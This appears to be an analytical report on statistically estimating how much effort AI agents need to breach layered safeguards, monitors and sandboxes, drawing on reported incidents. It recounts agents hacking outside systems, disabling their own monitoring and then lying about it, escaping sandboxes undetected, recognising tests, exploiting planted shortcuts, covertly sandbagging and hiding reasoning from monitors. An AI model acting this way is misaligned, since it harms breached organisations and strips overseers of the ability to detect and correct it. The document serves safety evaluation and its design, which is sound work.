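By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September.

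ABC News described two further cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring layer. On an attack graph, this step is an arrow that begins with a privilege the agent already has and lowers the chance of detection on every later arrow. One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

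Axios reports that Meta's models also broke into real systems during testing before release. Google confirmed a similar case, in which Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). To estimate step costs from these cases, an analyst would need to know how long the models worked, which safeguards were running and how many other runs failed.

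All of these breaches began inside a developer's own testing or training, whereas the security startup Cathedral attacked from outside. Its researchers said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

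If Cathedral's time is right, reaching those business records at that date required at most 12 hours of elapsed time. The total effort may have been greater, because several agents may have worked in parallel. The 12-hour limit also doesn't apply to every target in the company. Anthropic said that the intrusion did not expose model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and those may be much harder to reach. An AI agent deployed inside the company would start with different privileges, and might be able to skip the part that took Cathedral's agents 12 hours.

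### What a list of breaches leaves out

Calculating a success rate requires a count of attempts, but incident reports mostly record successes. OpenAI mentions that its agents also made unsuccessful attempts, but it doesn't give a number in its summary of the incident. Incident-reporting laws may bring more breaches to light without showing how many attempts were made.

Anthropic's search comes closest to a count. Its first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found six that had breached outside systems, or about 4 in 100,000. This figure would be a success rate only if the model in every run had found an open connection and tried to use it against someone else. If that had happened in only 60 runs, the success rate would be 10%. Anthropic also reviewed its recent internal tests and found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations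 without compromising anything outside. A list of breaches omits these near misses, which would help to estimate the cost of the first step.

Some successful breaches may also go unnoticed. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's first review missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts. A wider search then found no others of similar severity, which makes a large number of further cases less likely at Anthropic, but not at other developers.

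Repeated runs are weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs. The four Opus 4.7 runs all attacked the same real company after mistaking it for the same fictional one, so counting them as four independent successes would make the estimated rate look more precise than it is.

The organisations' explanations can change as well. On July 30, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it withdrew that judgment after finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It remained true that the connection had been open and the usual protections had been off. An analyst can rely on these basic facts about the safeguards more safely than on an early account of what a model believed.

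Most of the known incidents involved recklessness, not scheming, so the monitors may have done better on Anthropic's transcripts than they would against an agent that hides its actions. A scheming agent might also avoid the long, conspicuous runs seen in these tests and wait until fewer people were watching. But the tests ran without safeguards that a deployed agent would face, which made the breaches easier than in ordinary use. These biases work in opposite directions, and it is unclear from the incidents which is larger.

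## Evidence that would calibrate the estimates

Because incident reports rarely count failed attempts, developers also need tests in which somebody counts every attempt and decides beforehand what a breach is. No single test supplies every number in an attack graph, so a full programme needs several parts:

| Part of the programme | What it would pin down |
|---|---|
| Showing the same harmful actions to every layer | Each layer's miss rate, and how far the misses overlap |
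| Attacking the assembled stack | The joint miss rate, including the layers' effects on one another |
| Long attempts with a fixed budget | The effort that a step or a route takes |
| Unannounced alarm drills | How often and how fast an alarm leads to a shutdown |
| Planted weaknesses of known difficulty | Whether the attackers would have found a real weakness |
| Forecasts registered in advance | How well an analyst's probabilities match the results |
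| Repeats with new models and larger budgets | How quickly an estimate goes out of date |

### Thirty-one combinations of five layers

Five layers form 31 possible stacks: five single layers, ten pairs, ten groups of three, five groups of four and the full set. Testing each stack separately on 1,000 harmful actions would take 31,000 runs. Testing only the single layers takes 5,000 runs but doesn't measure overlap between them. Adding the ten pairs brings the total to 15,000 but still doesn't measure the joint miss rate of larger groups. Testing only the full stack takes 1,000 runs and measures its joint miss rate, but the developer still won't know which layer to replace.

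Testing takes fewer actions if every layer checks every action, even after one of them has blocked it. The developer can then calculate the miss rates for all 31 combinations of the five layers from one set of 1,000 actions. If testing stops at the first block, as a stack does in ordinary use, the same actions give only five of those rates, for the first layer, the first two, and so on. The developer wouldn't learn whether the other four layers would have caught what the first one blocked, and so couldn't tell whether the first one is needed.

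Yang used the cheaper design, and the study's records show how detailed the log must be. A service meant to run Claude Opus 5 answered 50 of 112 batches with an older version. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was the version name Yang logged with each call. Judging actions one at a time instead of in groups of ten also changed about 10% of the verdicts.

The shared-verdict design misses effects that occur only when the layers run in sequence. An early layer may alter what a later one receives, and five layers can run in 120 orders. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards and compared the results with predictions from attacks on each safeguard separately. All four pairs had breach rates 7 to 9 percentage points above the prediction, and none did better than its stronger member alone. Their predictions did not use shared verdicts, but shared verdicts would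 miss the same interactions.

A real block also changes what the agent does next. It may try another approach, or an alarm may end its session, and a verdict recorded after the block can't reproduce either outcome. A human reviewer who normally sees the ten actions a day that the other layers refer will probably judge differently when given a thousand.

Yang therefore recommends using the shared verdicts to choose the layers and then measuring the assembled stack. To estimate breach effort, that measurement must include an adaptive attacker.

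### What zero failures can show

Suppose a stack stops all of n harmful actions. If its true joint miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a joint miss. One joint miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in 10,000 for the same number of trials. If the developer then repairs the flaw, the count for the repaired stack starts from zero.

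Multiplying two layers' miss rates to estimate how often both miss the same action assumes that the layers fail independently. If each layer misses none of 300 actions, its miss rate is at most about 1%, so under that assumption 600 trials are enough to put the combined rate at or below about 1 in 10,000. Establishing the same limit without assuming independence would take about 30,000 trials of both layers together, with no action getting past both.

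To measure the joint miss rate, a reviewer needs to see only the actions that the other layers let through, so human review can be practical even with this many trials. If those layers miss 1% of 30,000 actions, the reviewer judges 300. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours instead of 2,500.

One part of Yang's collection contained 129 dangerous actions. The rules and the judge never both missed the same action, whichever judge was used, so the upper bound on their joint miss rate is 3/129, or about 2.3%. The rules missed only eight of the actions. Each judge caught all eight, but that is too few cases to rule out a judge that misses 31% of what gets past the rules.

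The bound also assumes that testers recognise every joint miss. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a person labelled 618 answers, most of them chosen because the automated grader had been inconsistent or had declined to judge. The grader had recognised 69% of the answers the person considered harmful. If a grader recognised only 69% of joint misses, the bound would rise from 3/n to 4.3/n, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 would require about 43,000 trials. AISI similarly treats its count of models' cheating attempts as a lower bound because the monitor that counts them may miss some.

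### Effort without a breach

Similar reasoning gives a lower bound on the mean effort needed for a breach. Under the constant-rate model with a mean effort of μ, the chance that attackers spend a total effort E without a breach is exp(−E/μ). This chance is 5% when μ is about E/3, so E/3 is a 95% lower bound on the mean. After 300 hours of attacks without a breach, the developer can say with 95% confidence that a breach takes at least about 100 hours on average. To show with the same confidence that a breach costs at least $1 million on average, testers would have to spend about $3 million without a breach.

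Most tests produce some breaches and some attempts that run out of time. Statisticians call an unfinished attempt censored: the tester knows that the breach needs more than the effort spent, but not how much more. A breach after effort t contributes λ exp(−λt) to the likelihood, which measures how well a rate λ explains the data. An unfinished attempt contributes exp(−λt). With r breaches and a total effort E over all attempts, the product is

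λʳ exp(−λE),

which is largest when λ = r/E. The estimated mean effort is therefore E/r, the rule that gave 16 hours for the ten contest teams with four successes in 64 hours. The 95% lower bound for those teams is 64/9.2, or about 7 hours. The divisor is 3 with no breach, 4.7 with one, 6.3 with two and 9.2 with four.

The formula is valid only if the reason an attempt stopped is unrelated to how close the agent was to succeeding. A time limit fixed in advance meets this condition, but detection may not. If monitors tend to catch an agent just before it succeeds, treating those attempts as ordinary unfinished ones makes the breach look harder than it is. If the agent gives up on hopeless attempts, the same treatment makes the breach look too easy. The log should therefore record why each attempt ended.

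Baiardi and Sammartino (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework for the Validation of Twin-Based Cyber Defense*, describe a suitable log. Their program runs thousands of simulated attacks on a digital copy of a network, each ending when it reaches its goal or a time limit. The program records every failed action in the attack graph as a timestamped arrow that returns to its starting point, so an analyst can count failures for each step instead of for whole attacks. The simulation can't calibrate the step costs, because it draws each outcome from a probability that somebody supplied. Real test results in the same format could replace those probabilities.

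### Long waits and repeated trials

The bound of E/3 depends on the assumption that the breach rate is constant. If attackers need 20 hours of learning before a breach is possible, and then 10 more on average to achieve one, thirty attempts of 10 hours each would all fail. The formula would then give a lower bound of 100 hours, although the true mean is 30.

If the time to breach is heavy-tailed, a single long attempt that fails may only have been one of the extremely long ones. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the chance that a breach takes more than E hours is at most μ/E, where μ is the mean time to breach. One attempt of 300 hours without a breach therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the mean is at least E/20, or 15 hours. In the extreme case, 95% of attempts succeed at once and the test was one of the other 5%.

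It is safer to run each attempt for the full time budget the developer worries about, and to count attempts instead of adding up hours. If thirty independent 10-hour attempts all fail, the chance of a breach within 10 hours is at most about 10%, whatever the distribution of breach times. The test gives no information about an agent that has 30 hours.

Both bounds also weaken when the trials resemble one another. On one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's models, results for the same 100 requests had a correlation of 0.62 between repeated runs. If each of several scenarios is run m times with a correlation of ρ between runs, n trials are worth roughly

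n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Three runs of 100 requests are then worth about 134 trials, not 300. A developer who reached 30,000 trials by running 100 scenarios 300 times each would have the equivalent of about 161. The upper bound would be 1.9% instead of 0.01%.

The correlation is hard to measure. Three pairs of runs on the second model gave 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. Even at their average of 0.30, the 30,000 trials would give only as much information as about 330 independent ones, so adding scenarios would help far more than repeating the existing ones.

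The same discount applies to total effort. If thirty copies of one model spend 10 hours each on the same idea, the developer may learn little more from the 300 hours than from the first 10. Different models, human experts and attackers with different starting notes would add more information per hour.

### Forecasts and planted weaknesses

Calibration needs estimates that analysts can't adjust after seeing the result. Before an exercise, each analyst should register an estimated probability of a breach within a stated budget, along with the model's version, its access, the response to alarms and the definition of a breach. Afterwards, the organisers can score each forecast with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a breach, 0 for no breach).

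Suppose attackers breach 6 of 20 sandboxes. An analyst who gave every sandbox a 10% chance of being breached gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), the same as one who gave every sandbox 50%. An analyst who gave every sandbox 30% scores 0.21. Another analyst gave 50% to ten sandboxes, five of which were breached, and 10% to the other ten, one of which was breached, and scores 0.17. The last two analysts both expected six breaches, but the last one scored better by distinguishing weak sandboxes from strong ones.

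Twenty sandboxes are too few to show whether a forecast of 1 in 10,000 is right, but analysts can still register forecasts for its parts, such as the chance that one step succeeds, the time until an alarm leads to a shutdown, or the share of what the rules miss that a judge also misses. If those forecasts fail, analysts have no reason to trust the estimate built from them.

Before collecting the final verdicts, Yang registered a second, looser test of whether the rules and the judges fail independently, and required that pairs of judges known to overlap fail the test. All four pairings of rules with judges passed, but so did one of the overlapping pairs of judges, so Yang discarded the test. Without that control, the study could have reported that its layers were independent based on a test that missed a known overlap.

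Planted weaknesses provide a similar control for attackers. If attackers find no way out of a sandbox, either the sandbox is strong or the attackers are weak. To test the attackers, the developer can hide ten weaknesses in a copy of the sandbox, each rated by how long it took experts to find it without knowing about it beforehand. Attackers who find all the one-hour weaknesses but none of the 40-hour ones haven't shown that the sandbox would resist 40 hours of expert work.

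The share of planted weaknesses found also gives a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If the attackers find 8 of 10 planted weaknesses and 4 real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real ones, which suggests 5 in total, with 1 still undiscovered. This works only if the planted weaknesses are as hard to find as the real ones. If the planted ones are easier to find, more real ones remain than this estimate suggests.

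### New models and larger budgets

Breach effort changes when either the attacker or the safeguards improve, so tests should change only one at a time. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports that AISI's experts needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold increase. That result measures the effect of better safeguards against human attackers. To measure the effect of better attackers, a developer has to keep an old safeguard stack unchanged and run each new model against it. Because the price of computation is falling, the developer should record effort in tokens and hours as well as in dollars.

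Varying the budget tests the constant-rate model. If 10% of attempts succeed with a $1,000 budget, then at a constant rate 65% should succeed with $10,000. A result of 30% would suggest that some cases are easy and the rest are very hard. A result of 95% would suggest that the attacker learns as it goes, so tests with small budgets would badly understate the danger from large ones.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) makes one such comparison across models. A Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test in simulated sandboxes with a monitor that read only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried to escape. The rate was 32% for a model code-named DERWENT and below 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught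 nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so a stronger sandbox may raise the agent's risk of being caught as well as the effort of escaping.

The 45% undetected escape rate excludes the runs that Mythos 5.2 refused, 64% of the total. If that share also held in the weakest sandbox, undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs there. An estimate of breach effort should start from the 45%, because the estimate assumes an agent that tries to escape. But the model chose which runs to refuse, and the ones it attempted may have been easier or less alarming.

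### A model that recognises the test

The model may also detect that it is being tested. In 96% of the runs of one test, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found test recognition in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro too.

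A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in ordinary use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results strongly, and giving it a false objective shifted them strongly in the opposite direction.

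A single added sentence did make one newer model cheat less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted shortcut that let it cheat. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by mentioning that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but Fable 5.2 did exploit accidental flaws in another benchmark task. A weakness that looks planted may therefore give a misleadingly low rate of exploitation. The added sentence also named what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

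Developers publish more about how often models recognise tests than about what the recognition changes. Test awareness shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the situation from AISI's incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and awareness of the test.

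A model's beliefs about its surroundings can weaken a test's lower bound on breach effort, but not its upper bound. If the model breaches the stack, the effort it spent is an upper bound on the least effort needed, whatever it believed. But a model that fails may not have tried. If it tries during only a tenth of its 300 test hours, the lower bound on mean effort falls from 100 hours to 10, and if it never tries, the test gives no lower bound.

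Bad behaviour in a test is also evidence about inclination, even when the model says its targets aren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it targeted were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

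### Deliberate underperformance

A model that underperforms on purpose, often called sandbagging, would make safeguards look stronger than they are without leaving an obvious trace. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that at the end of 2025 AISI had found that models could sometimes do this when prompted, but had no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously. That finding is now out of date, since *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites a misalignment report by OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforming in safety research. N8 Programs doubts that the models have a typical schemer's motives, but underperformance distorts a measurement equally whatever the motive. The case concerns research tasks, and it is uncertain whether any model has held back in a test of its ability to breach safeguards.

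Reading the model's reasoning is the simplest way to check whether it tried, but this check is getting weaker. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they can't keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew that a monitor was watching. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

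Another approach is to train a copy of the model on successful attempts and test it again. If its score rises sharply after a handful of examples, the model probably already had the ability. It may have deliberately underperformed on the first test, or it may have misunderstood the task. If the score stays the same, the model may lack the ability, or the examples may have been too unlike the test. The developer can use the higher score to estimate breach effort without knowing why the first score was lower. But a stack that has never been breached provides no successful attempts to train on.

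In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In such a game, one team prepares models that underperform and another tries to identify them. The prepared models are known cases, like planted weaknesses, but a model that sandbags without having been prepared to may hide it differently.

A developer can also compare a new model with the trend across older ones. If older models steadily improved at finding planted weaknesses, but the newest does worse than its ordinary programming results would predict, the developer should suspect the test before crediting the safeguards. Human experts and older models can also attack the same stack with the same access. Their successes give upper bounds on how hard the stack is to breach, and these bounds don't depend on the new model's honesty. Their failures don't show that the new model would fail.

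### Who could supply the data

Outside evaluators who work inside the companies are best placed to count attempts. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

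Calculating a success rate from logs requires a definition of an attempt, for instance any run in which the agent acts to gain a privilege it wasn't given. The evaluators would then need to publish how many such runs they found, how much effort each used, how each layer responded and why the run ended. They could publish most of this even with redactions, because none of it requires describing the technique.

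They would also have to measure what share of incidents their search finds. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an automated first stage reduced about 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again, but with so few incidents, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share it finds is only 47%. If they planted 60 artificial incidents that resembled real ones and the search found every one, that bound would rise to about 95%.

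Government testers already publish some information about attempts as well as breaches. AISI's report on the Mythos 5 incident, for example, gave the total number of runs. AISI has also described a failed attempt. After a configuration error made its test impossible, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from outside and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, so a list of breaches would have left it out.

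Collecting such data is itself risky. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now controls internet access more tightly and monitors tests as they run. These changes make the tests safer but also change the test conditions, so analysts shouldn't treat results from before and after the pause as one series.

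Reporting laws will add less evidence. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 1, 2027. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns actual harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. A serious failed attempt could therefore qualify, but an ordinary blocked action would not. To estimate breach effort, a regulator would have to request the number of attempts separately.
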